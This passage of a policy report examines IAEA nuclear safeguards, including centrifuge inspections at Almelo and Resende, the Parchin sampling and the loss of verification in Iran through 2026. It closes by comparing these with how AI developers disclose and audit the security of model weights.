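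The IAEA has taken this further with its "state-level concept", under which it plans inspections for the state as a whole instead of applying the same checklist to every plant of a given type. Its staff first list the routes by which the state could acquire material for a bomb, such as diverting declared uranium to a hidden enrichment plant. They estimate how long each route would take and class it as near term (up to two years), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). They give more attention to routes that are faster or involve more sensitive material. They then set a target for detecting each step and choose the inspections, visits and analysis needed to meet it.

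Two states with identical agreements may therefore receive different amounts of inspection. Russia and several other governments have objected that this allows discrimination, because agency officials could treat a state more harshly based on political judgements or a rival's intelligence. The agency answers that it can "differentiate between States without discrimination" if it relies on a state's technical capabilities, its type of agreement and the conclusion the agency has already reached about it.

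The agency revised its method between 2019 and 2024 to make the estimates more consistent. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped it define a model secret plant with standard processing times, so that analysts would not invent a different one for each state. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the revised method to 45 states. The expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them.

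That is reassuring about the method, but all 45 states already had the broader conclusion. The agency has not yet applied it to the states it has more doubts about, where a charge of discrimination would be harder to answer. A state would also find the charge hard to prove, because it would have to compare its own treatment with that of others, and the agency's yearly implementation reports don't give results under the protocol for individual states.

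The objection is also hard to reconcile with what states asked for in 1997. A checklist is easy to apply equally, but it is mechanical, and many governments had complained about mechanical checking. In a paper for its Board, the IAEA (2014) defended the state-level concept by arguing that it let staff concentrate on technical objectives "instead of mechanistically carrying out safeguards activities". An inspectorate that uses judgement will treat some states differently from others, and the best it can do is show that its reasons are technical and that it applies them to everyone.

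### States outside the protocol

A state with a comprehensive agreement has no obligation to conclude an additional protocol, but if it does, it must accept all the protocol's measures. The five nuclear-weapon states each choose which measures to accept. When the Board approved the text in 1997, India, Pakistan, Cuba and Israel said it was not relevant to them, although Cuba and India later concluded protocols.

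In mid-2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force. Many have hardly any nuclear activity, but the group also includes Argentina and Brazil, which have enrichment technology, and Egypt, which is building its first nuclear power station. Pakistan and Israel do not have one in force either.

A government planning a secret weapons programme has an obvious reason not to join the protocol. A state that stays out can't receive the broader conclusion, and everyone can see why. But the agency then has only the access it had under the older agreement, and special inspections if it is prepared to ask for them. A state can also apply the measures provisionally before the protocol enters into force, without being bound to keep them, as Iran did until February 2021.

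## Disputes over what inspectors may see

Under the Additional Protocol's managed access rules, a state and the IAEA work out what inspectors may see in a particular building. Governments had been arguing about this since the 1970s, before the protocol existed, mostly over plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a thin cylinder, the rotor, so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. A plant pipes many centrifuges together into cascades. Rotors and bearings are very hard to make, so companies and governments guard the designs. But inspectors have good reason to enter the cascade hall, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material if someone rearranges its pipes.

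### Refused entry at Almelo

Perricos recalls in the PNNL series that when the agency first tried to inspect the centrifuge plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, the plant refused to let inspectors in. They could work outside the hall, but he says that from there they could give no assurance that the plant wasn't diverting uranium or enriching it beyond the declared level.

Almelo belonged to Urenco, a consortium set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, and the three governments disagreed about what access to allow. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses released government papers to show that by late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for Almelo. Disputes over access had already delayed a standard approach for more than a decade.

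In November 1980 the three Urenco countries, Japan, Australia and the United States began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. They needed to know what inspectors could learn only by entering the cascade hall, where uranium is enriched. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) examined each step of cheating at a planned American plant. They concluded that access to the hall would help inspectors detect illicit enrichment and any changes to the machines or pipes that made it possible, but would not help them catch someone taking uranium off the site.

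In the American paper, Gordon and colleagues considered 290 combinations of methods and locations and reduced them to ten examples worth studying. One idea was to keep inspectors out of the sensitive area and have the plant's staff carry sealed instruments around it. The inspectorate could then ask for measurements with almost no notice, because the operator would not have to hide anything from a visitor first. But the inspectorate would need proof of where each instrument had been and whether the staff had used it properly. Gordon and colleagues judged this the most technically difficult approach and thought it might not be practical. The IAEA tried something similar in Iran 34 years later.

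The project took two and a half years. It concluded that the best solution was "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls, according to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. West Germany and Japan still disagreed with the United States about whether safeguards should look for undeclared activities at all. But they agreed on what an inspector would do in the halls, and all six governments promised to accept the approach at their own centrifuge plants.

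### Pipes without rotors

According to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), inspectors make these visits between four and fourteen times a year, at times the operator can't predict, and typically expect to enter the hall within two hours of giving notice.

Inside the cascade hall, inspectors look for unreported equipment that could feed uranium into the cascades or draw it off. They also check whether anyone has connected cascades in series, which would enrich the gas further. They compare the pipes with reference photographs to spot changes. The photographs are sensitive, so they normally stay at the plant. The national authorities and the IAEA jointly seal the container that holds them, so neither can open it without the other finding out.

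Inspectors also measure radiation from the main pipes, but they get only a pass or fail result. As *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* explains, this verifies that the enrichment is below 20%, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors don't need an exact reading, which might reveal something to an outsider about how the operator runs the cascade. Since 1996, they have also wiped surfaces in the halls to check for traces of uranium.

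Inspectors do not need to see inside a centrifuge's casing, which holds the rotor, the bearings and the scoops that draw gas out. Most plants keep cameras out of the centrifuge hall. The IAEA's guide for designers of enrichment plants recommends planning a fixed route that lets inspectors see the pipes but not the secret equipment. It allows curtains and covers only where restricting access to a location can't protect the secret.

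Two hours' notice is too short for an operator to rebuild the pipework. But the arrangement has a loophole in some countries, because inspectors can't make these visits at night, at weekends or on holidays.

The design of the approach left a larger gap because it did not address undeclared feed, as Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) point out in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*. An operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it to the normal level for reactor fuel, and send it to a secret plant for further enrichment. The pipes would look right and the instrument would read below 20%. The accounts would also balance, because they would omit both the extra feed and the extra product. The IAEA has since added random inspections and a "mailbox", a secure computer in which the operator records cylinder movements before knowing whether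 inspectors will come to check them.

Enrichment plants have also grown too large for the inspection schedule. Boyer and colleagues conclude that unannounced visits can detect the production of highly enriched uranium in time only if a plant would need 20 to 30 days to make a significant quantity, which is likely only at small plants. Fourteen visits a year are 26 days apart on average, and four are three months apart. The operator of a large plant could make enough for a bomb and restore the original piping between two visits.

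Boyer and colleagues recommend instruments that stay in the plant and measure everything that passes through. Operators may worry that a constant stream of data would reveal how they run the plant, so the team considers sending the International Atomic Energy Agency only a coloured status light each day, from green for normal to red for a serious loss of data. This would protect the operator's secrets, but inspectors would lack the data they need to confirm that the instruments had done the checks.

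### The panels at Resende

Brazil built its own centrifuge plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and in 2004 it put the machines behind panels. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that Brazil said the design was new and commercially sensitive, while the IAEA wanted to see more of the centrifuges to make sure nobody was diverting uranium. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), Brazil repeatedly denied inspectors full access, although the agency was already inspecting ten other centrifuge plants. In April, inspectors could only look around the outside of the plant and watch uranium arrive and leave.

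A Brazilian diplomat quoted in *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility* argued that the dispute was a false problem. The diplomat said the agency could test the surroundings and the uranium entering and leaving the machines, so "visual access is not indispensable".

He was partly right. Boyer and colleagues give yearly figures for a model plant more than twice as large as the one Brazil was planning.

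| Stream | Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 923,484 kg | 0.711% | 6,566 kg |
| Enriched product | 73,522 kg | 5% | 3,676 kg |
| Depleted tails | 849,962 kg | 0.34% | 2,890 kg |

As in the South African calculation, the product and tails must add up to the feed, both for total uranium and for uranium-235. Inspectors can check this in the storage area by weighing cylinders and measuring their enrichment, without seeing a centrifuge. At this plant, the standard error in the uranium-235 balance would be about 13 kg. Multiplying that by 3.29, as the IAEA used to do for plutonium plants, gives a smallest detectable loss of about 43 kg, which is below the 75 kg significant quantity for low-enriched uranium.

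*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, warned that the amount of unaccounted-for uranium at Resende could be considerable. The figures suggest the problem is much greater at the largest plants. At a plant with 18 times the capacity of the model plant, the smallest detectable loss would be about 776 kg, or ten significant quantities.

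But the cylinder accounts were not enough even at a small plant. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains only 25 kg of uranium-235, and that much could go missing unnoticed within a 43 kg margin. Inspectors therefore also needed to know how the operator had connected the machines.

On 19 October, Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels, according to the Arms Control Association. Uranium can enter or leave a centrifuge only through a pipe, so inspectors who can follow every pipe that passes through the panels can see whether anyone has linked the cascades in series or added a place to draw off gas. They can then treat the space behind the panels as a closed box, but only if there is no other way out, so they also had to check the plant against its design. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) quotes the head of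 Brazil's nuclear commission as saying that the visit would allow this check, and adds that the three inspectors were to judge whether the restrictions would impede their work.

The inspectors returned in November 2004. MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004) reported that on November 25 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed an agreement in principle. Inspectors would see the piping and connections but not the centrifuges.

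The casings at Urenco's Almelo plant hid the rotors, and Brazil's panels at Resende hid the casings as well. The panels made it harder to judge how much uranium the plant could enrich. The IAEA's design guide says that at some plants the agency compares the declared output with the plant's designed capacity, which can help reveal undeclared feed. Inspectors who can't see the machines have to rely more on the operator's description of them. Brazil also had no Additional Protocol, so the agency had less access elsewhere in the country to make up for this.

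The panels may also have hidden where the design came from. Brazil's science minister said the technology was entirely Brazilian, but the Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes persistent rumours that it was based on a Urenco or Pakistani design. The Wisconsin Project thought the design's origin was the real secret. It says there was evidence that Brazil had received help from Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge company. Brazil arrested Schaab in 1996, and Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling blueprints to Iraq. An expert who saw the centrifuges might have recognised the design, but inspectors could not identify it by weighing cylinders.

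A limit on what inspectors see is tolerable if they can still answer their question by other means they control. At Resende they could choose the cylinders, measure them with their own instruments and trace the pipes, which gave them a good way to check whether Brazil was diverting declared uranium or producing highly enriched uranium. They had no comparable way to find out who had designed the centrifuges. The agency could accept that because its job was to account for nuclear material, and the origin of the machines mainly concerned governments trying to stop the trade in centrifuge technology.

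### Samples from Parchin

Iran and the IAEA disagreed over access to Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, and over who would wipe surfaces there with cloth to collect samples. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in a building at Parchin around 2000 to test explosives for a nuclear weapon. Inspectors had visited other buildings at the complex in 2005, and in early 2012 they asked to see this one. Iran refused, saying it was a conventional military site. Satellite images then showed Iran demolishing structures, moving earth and resurfacing the ground around the building.

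In July 2015, when Iran concluded a nuclear deal with six world powers, it also made a confidential arrangement with the IAEA about Parchin. That September, Iranian technicians wiped surfaces inside the building and gave the samples to the IAEA. Iran's atomic energy organisation said no inspectors were present during the sampling. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, and his head of safeguards walked through the building on 20 September.

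Critics objected that the agency could not guarantee the chain of custody, the unbroken record of who has handled a sample from collection to the laboratory. A seal protects the sample only after the bag is closed, so a technician who wanted a clean result could first swap the cloth, wipe the wrong place, or wipe the right place too lightly. Heinonen, who had run the agency's Iran investigation until 2010, said he could think of no similar arrangement.

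Amano replied that Iran had not taken over the inspection. He said the agency had monitored the sampling and could confirm that the samples were authentic and came from the places it was interested in. IAEA officials added that they had let other states' staff take the swipe samples dozens of times before.

This was a reasonable answer to the charge that Iran could have handed over samples from anywhere, but it was less convincing on how well the technicians had wiped the surfaces. Gordon and colleagues had seen the same difficulty with the sealed instruments in 1981, when they wanted to verify both where the staff had taken a measurement and whether they had done it correctly. A camera can show which wall a technician is wiping, but it can't easily show how hard he is pressing or whether he has reached into a crack. The earlier cases don't help much either unless those states had as strong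 a reason as Iran to want a clean sample. The agency did not publish the procedure, so outsiders could not judge for themselves.

In December 2015, the IAEA reported that the samples contained two particles of what appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. It also said that its evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for making explosives, and that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened. This work probably reduced assurance more than the sampling arrangement did, because even if inspectors had wiped the walls themselves in September 2015, Iran would already have had more than three years to clean and refurbish the building.

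The Board closed its investigation that month. In 2018, Israeli agents took a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that opposed the nuclear deal, says in *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019) that the files show more explosive tests at Parchin than the agency had reported. A nearly clean wipe was weak evidence about what Iran had done there, because tests with conventional explosives need not leave any uranium behind. The files don't prove that anyone tampered with the samples.

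Parchin therefore only partly meets the test. The agency had a say in where the samples were taken and controlled their analysis, but it did not control the person taking them or the condition of the building.

### Inspectors and intelligence services in Iraq

The operators at Almelo and Resende worried that inspectors would take away a design, but the best-known leaks of European centrifuge designs came from people who worked in the industry. Abdul Qadeer Khan copied Urenco designs while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. Schaab had also been an insider. The agency's precautions, such as keeping photographs at the plant, seem proportionate to this record. A state can also refuse a particular inspector.

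UNSCOM, the UN body that worked alongside the IAEA in Iraq, is a more troubling case. It inspected for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and by the mid-1990s it suspected that the security services protecting Saddam Hussein were also hiding weapons documents. To find the documents, inspectors had to study how those services moved and communicated, and visit their buildings. The same information would be very useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow or kill Saddam.

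Iraq accused the inspectors of spying and tried to limit their access. In 1996, Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM, agreed that only a small team would enter sites Iraq called sensitive, and only after a senior Iraqi official had arrived. In 1998, the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, agreed that diplomats would accompany inspectors into eight presidential sites. The inspectors found the buildings largely empty.

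These limits do not meet the test that the Resende arrangement met, because Iraq could destroy papers during a delay at the gate and inspectors had no other way to recover the evidence. Papers, unlike uranium, leave no traces. Iraq was also protecting a real secret, but panels would not have helped, because the secret was who worked in the building and how they communicated.

Iraq's accusation was partly true. UNSCOM had itself been listening to Iraqi radio traffic, with equipment and help from several governments, to learn how Iraq hid things. In early 1999, American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that US intelligence services had taken over much of the eavesdropping and did not share everything they heard with UNSCOM. The newspapers also reported that these services had hidden equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera system, without telling UNSCOM, to intercept Iraqi military communications.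 The US government said its help had been meant to support the inspections. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM by then, denied that he had let anyone use it for spying. Ekéus later said that the United States and other governments had pressed for information outside UNSCOM's mandate, including Saddam Hussein's whereabouts.

No public inquiry established how much intelligence the United States gathered in this way or what it did with it. Some commentators thought the intelligence had helped to choose targets for the four days of American and British air strikes in December 1998, which hit several security service buildings. Iraq had certainly deceived inspectors for years, so its obstruction cannot be attributed to fear of espionage alone. But the reports made Iraq's objection much harder for other governments to dismiss.

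The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return. For almost four years, nobody could search for undeclared weapons work, although from January 2000 the IAEA could check the declared uranium still at Tuwaitha each year. Governments relied on intelligence estimates instead, and the most important ones were wrong. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no revived nuclear programme.

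The test applied at Resende and Parchin was whether inspectors could still learn what they needed to know. In Iraq, the government also needed to know who else would receive the inspectors' information. The UN tried to address this in December 1999 by replacing UNSCOM with a new inspectorate. Its inspectors worked for the UN, whereas many of UNSCOM's had been on loan from their governments. Its head, Hans Blix, followed the IAEA's practice of accepting intelligence from governments but giving them nothing in return. Iraq admitted his inspectors in November 2002.

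## Iran, 2021–2026: declarations without inspection

The IAEA argued with Brazil at Resende and with Iran at Parchin over what inspectors could see or touch in the buildings they reached. Since June 2025, Iran has kept inspectors away from its most important nuclear buildings altogether. Its safeguards agreement is still in force, and it has declared 22 nuclear facilities under it, but the agency can't check what has happened at most of them.

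The agency lost its view of the programme in stages, beginning in February 2021. It may never fully recover some of what it lost, even if Iran readmits inspectors everywhere.

### Why resuming the cameras is not enough

Seals and cameras give inspectors an unbroken record, called continuity of knowledge, that lets them keep relying on an old measurement. The damage from a gap in that record depends on what they are tracking.

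Suppose a state has 20 sealed cylinders of uranium in storage and a workshop that makes centrifuge rotors. Inspectors have measured every cylinder, and their cameras have recorded the workshop making 500 rotors. The state then cuts the seals and switches off the cameras. Two months later, it lets the inspectors restore both.

At the store, the inspectors can recover most of the lost information by measuring all 20 cylinders again. If one holds less uranium than recorded, they won't know when the missing uranium left or where it went. At the workshop, there may be nothing to measure, because the staff could have made 50 rotors or 400 during the gap and sent them anywhere. The cameras will record every new rotor from now on, but any total the inspectors calculate will include an unknown number from those two months.

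### Recordings the agency could not watch

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and much closer monitoring than its safeguards agreement required, in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors could visit the Natanz enrichment plant every day. The agency monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which ordinary safeguards don't cover because the workshops contain no nuclear material. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol provisionally. In 2020, according to Crisis Group, inspectors used it to take environmental samples at one of two locations the agency was concerned about.

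The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the enrichment limits in 2019. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol and ended the inspectors' access to the centrifuge workshops. It also stopped following a rule called modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the agency about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one.

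Under a temporary arrangement, the agency's cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings and would hand them over only if the sanctions ended. The cameras became a bargaining tool. In September 2021, Western governments dropped a planned resolution criticising Iran after it agreed to prolong some of the monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. In June 2022, the Board passed a critical resolution, and Iran removed 27 cameras.

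From then on, nobody outside Iran was recording how many centrifuges it made. The agency later told its Board that it could not fill this gap in its knowledge. Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants under the ordinary safeguards agreement and could see the centrifuges installed there, but they could not tell how many others Iran had made and stored elsewhere.

### The last figures for the stock

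Because of those visits, the agency also had good figures for enriched uranium until the day the bombing began. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June, estimates the stock of uranium hexafluoride on 13 June 2025. The table's last two columns apply the agency's significant quantities to these figures, with all the uranium in each row counted as enriched to the top of its range.

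| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

The bottom row is the most worrying because uranium enriched to 60% needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has produced uranium at this level. As solid uranium hexafluoride, 440.9 kg of uranium would take up about 130 litres, less than a bathtub holds, although operators must divide it among many small containers for safety.

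The agency had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% uranium and estimated the other 8 kg from information Iran provided and the plants' past operating records. Those 8 kg contain just under 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. Before the strikes, the unverified part of the stock was therefore too small to make a bomb. Since then, the agency has been unable to verify any of the stock.

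Iran's stock was an estimated 440.9 kg on one day in June 2025. News reports still often give that figure as its size, but the agency says it can't provide any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts.

### Two wars and a narrowing list of visits

Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month.

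On the first day, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility (IAEA, 2025). Iran has not said whether it moved the highly enriched uranium or what happened to it. The 60% uranium likely survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

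On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending co-operation with the agency. Inspectors nevertheless returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station in late August, and in September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections at all declared facilities. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium.

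The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dated 27 February 2026, shows that by mid-February Iran had let inspectors at least once into every undamaged facility that held nuclear material. It had not let them into any of the bombed facilities, seven of which had held declared nuclear material before the attacks.

In early February, satellite images added to the agency's concern by showing regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Iran might have been removing the uranium, or workers might only have been repairing or reinforcing the entrance. The agency asked to visit and verify the stock. Iran answered that the tunnels had been illegally attacked and that normal safeguards were "untenable".

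The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency again stopped inspecting. Inspectors next visited Bushehr on 1–3 June. On 24 June, Grossi was confident that they would return to the other sites too (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026), but they did not. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, says that the United States signed a memorandum with Iran in June and broke it three weeks later by resuming its attacks.

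Inspectors went to Bushehr again in September. Its reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, so inspectors learned nothing about the 60% uranium from these visits. The agency's timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to verify the stock for seventeen months.

### The plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025, the day before the first attacks, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. The Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement that day for failing to co-operate over undeclared nuclear material. The agency asked for immediate access to the new plant, Iran agreed, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but cancelled when the bombing started.

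On a first visit to a new plant, inspectors normally compare the building with its design information, check where uranium can enter and leave, and decide where to put cameras and seals. They never made these checks at Isfahan. Under modified Code 3.1, Iran should have told the agency about the plant when it decided to build it, so the agency could have known its location and layout much earlier. The older rule, which Iran went back to in 2021, normally requires design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

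In February 2026, the agency offered to examine the plant's design information at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation and, if possible, to inspect the plant immediately afterwards. Iran had said that the plant had come under military attack but had not said whether it held nuclear material. The agency could not confirm the attack because it did not know where the plant was.

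In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA said it still did not know the exact location or status of an Iranian enrichment plant, or "whether it contains nuclear material", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the tunnel network at Isfahan, but a senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown.

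Iran's declaration gives the agency the name of a plant, its purpose and a city. This is equally consistent with an empty tunnel, a hall full of wrecked machines or a working enrichment plant. The difference matters because the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, and nobody outside Iran knows how many spare centrifuges it has.

The Isfahan declaration doesn't give inspectors a place to visit, whereas even Iraq's false declaration about Tarmiya did. Analysts can't identify the right building in satellite photographs either. The declaration has some legal value because Iran has admitted that the plant exists and so can't dismiss a request to visit it as groundless. But it provides almost no assurance about what is happening at the plant.

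### The argument at the Board

In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes this as the first such referral in 20 years, and as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions. The two sides repeated their arguments when the Board met again in November.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, although inspectors had long been ready to return and no technical obstacle prevented them from visiting the bombed sites. In September the same governments had also said that nuclear safety was no obstacle, according to the UK government's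 *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

Neither statement addresses the danger of another attack, which Iran emphasises. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities. At the November meeting, Najafi argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV.

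Najafi had set out the legal argument in September. His *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) cites the international law of treaties, which he says allows a state to suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform. He points out that the agency itself withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons. He also says Iran has "neither stopped nor suspended" its safeguards obligations, which is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

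The safety argument is strongest against visits to bombed sites, where inspectors and their escorts could be killed. It doesn't explain why Iran can't send a written report on its uranium or show the agency the Isfahan plant's drawings in an office in Tehran.

Iran's other objection, that inspections expose sensitive information, does apply to documents. Iran complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and said it needed assurance that nobody would disclose or misuse what it provided. A report giving the location of the uranium, or of the Isfahan plant, would be very useful to anyone planning to bomb them. The fear of leaks also has some basis, since Reuters and the Associated Press both saw the agency's confidential November report on the day it went to member states. The agency guards detailed safeguards data more closely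 than reports meant for governments, but Iran would still have to trust the agency to keep a secret that two hostile states badly want.

This problem is harder than the panels at Resende, because Iran is trying to protect the location itself, and inspectors can't verify a stock without going to it. But if the agency accepted secrecy as a reason to stay away, any state under threat could stop inspections of its most dangerous material. Grossi told Iran in February that its co-operation could not depend on the removal of "perceived threats".

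Najafi also blames the war for the agency's loss of continuity of knowledge. The war reasonably explains how the gap in the uranium record began, although Iran's refusals have since prolonged it. But the agency lost continuity of knowledge about the centrifuges before the war, because Iran ended access to the workshops in 2021 and removed the cameras in 2022. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) notes that the agency reported a loss of continuity of knowledge in May 2025, before the first strikes.

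In its November report, the agency encouraged Iran to take gradual steps towards readmitting inspectors. By 4 December, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) had posted no further statement on the subject.

### Building a new baseline

If Iran agreed to full inspections tomorrow, the agency would first ask for a new declaration as a starting point. In July 2025 it requested a special report on all the enriched uranium, along with updated design information for the bombed facilities. In the report, Iran would have to state what it moved, what the strikes destroyed and where the rest is now. In *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Japan's ambassador, Kaifu (2025), urged Iran to submit the report without delay, while acknowledging the difficulties at the damaged sites.

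Inspectors would then have to find and measure the material. Intact cylinders are simple to weigh and sample, but some may be under rubble, and others may have leaked. Suppose inspectors recover 399 kg of the 60% uranium and Iran says the remaining 42 kg escaped into a collapsed hall. That is less than a tenth of the old stock, but it contains about 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity. The inspectors would have to estimate whether residues in the debris could plausibly add up to 42 kg, and their estimate might be very imprecise.

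Even finding all 440.9 kg would not show what Iran did in the meantime. It could have enriched other uranium in a plant the agency has never seen, with centrifuges nobody counted. The third task would therefore be to reconstruct the missing period, which began in 2021 for the centrifuges and in June 2025 for the uranium.

South Africa's case shows that old operating records can support such a reconstruction if the state opens them and makes its staff available. In Iran, the agency would want the workshops' production and purchasing records and any surviving camera recordings from 2021 and 2022. It could compare Iran's account of the uranium with satellite images, such as those showing the vehicles at the tunnel entrance. It would also need the wider access given by the Additional Protocol to look for undeclared sites.

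Iran's records are likely to be worse than South Africa's, because bombs have hit many of the buildings that held them, and Iran could blame the bombing for any that are missing. Centrifuges would be even harder to account for. In South Africa, inspectors could check their calculations against the uranium in storage, but a stored centrifuge that has never held uranium leaves no radioactive trace. The agency could probably only estimate a range for the number of these centrifuges, and the top of that range would determine how large a secret plant it had to look for.

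## AI security audits today: what developers report and what reviewers see

Iran is legally required to let inspectors verify its uranium, but isn't doing so. AI developers usually don't have to show outsiders their weight-access logs, so what outsiders know about the security of model weights depends mostly on what developers choose to publish and whom they hire to check.

### Security claims in developers' own documents

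Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous, and system cards, which describe individual models. System cards usually contain far more about a model's capabilities than about who could copy it.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections, known as ASL-3, for its model Claude Opus 4 and gave a fairly detailed account of how it secured the model's weights. It described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at skilled non-state attackers. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

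OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists regular checks by outside auditors among its security measures. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. The levels come from RAND, an American research institute, whose five-step scale runs from security against amateur hackers to security against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

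| Claim or commitment | What an outsider would need to test it | What a good result would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must authorise access to the weights | The access log, the matching approvals, and a trial in which one person tries alone | Copies on systems that don't enforce the rule |
| Data can leave only slowly | Permission to try sending out a large dummy file | Other routes, such as a drive that somebody carries out |
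| More than 100 controls are in place | A list of them | Whether they work |
| Security matches a given RAND level | A long trial attack by skilled testers | Attackers who are better than the testers |
| Outside auditors check the controls | The auditors' reports, including what they covered | Anything the auditors did not cover |

An outsider can't carry out any of these tests using published documents alone. The limit on outgoing data is the easiest claim to express as a number. At 10 megabits per second, a 1.8-terabyte model would take almost 17 days to transfer out, which gives security staff a good chance of noticing. At 1 gigabit per second, it would take four hours. Anthropic did not publish its limit, and it had a fair reason not to, since the number would also help a thief.

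The developers' audits may well be thorough, but outsiders may learn only that an audit took place, not what the auditors saw. Anthropic's policy at the time called for auditors to test a sample of the controls and for independent experts to attack its systems, but the findings were to go to the company's management. OpenAI's framework provides for public summaries "where appropriate".

### California and the European Union

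California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

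A developer may black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. It must then describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years, as long as a safeguards agreement requires a country to keep nuclear records. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as a materially false statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk.

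SB 53 gives outside reviewers no right to see records. It requires a developer to report the theft of its model weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. This requirement would not cover a case where a thief had copied a model but not yet used it.

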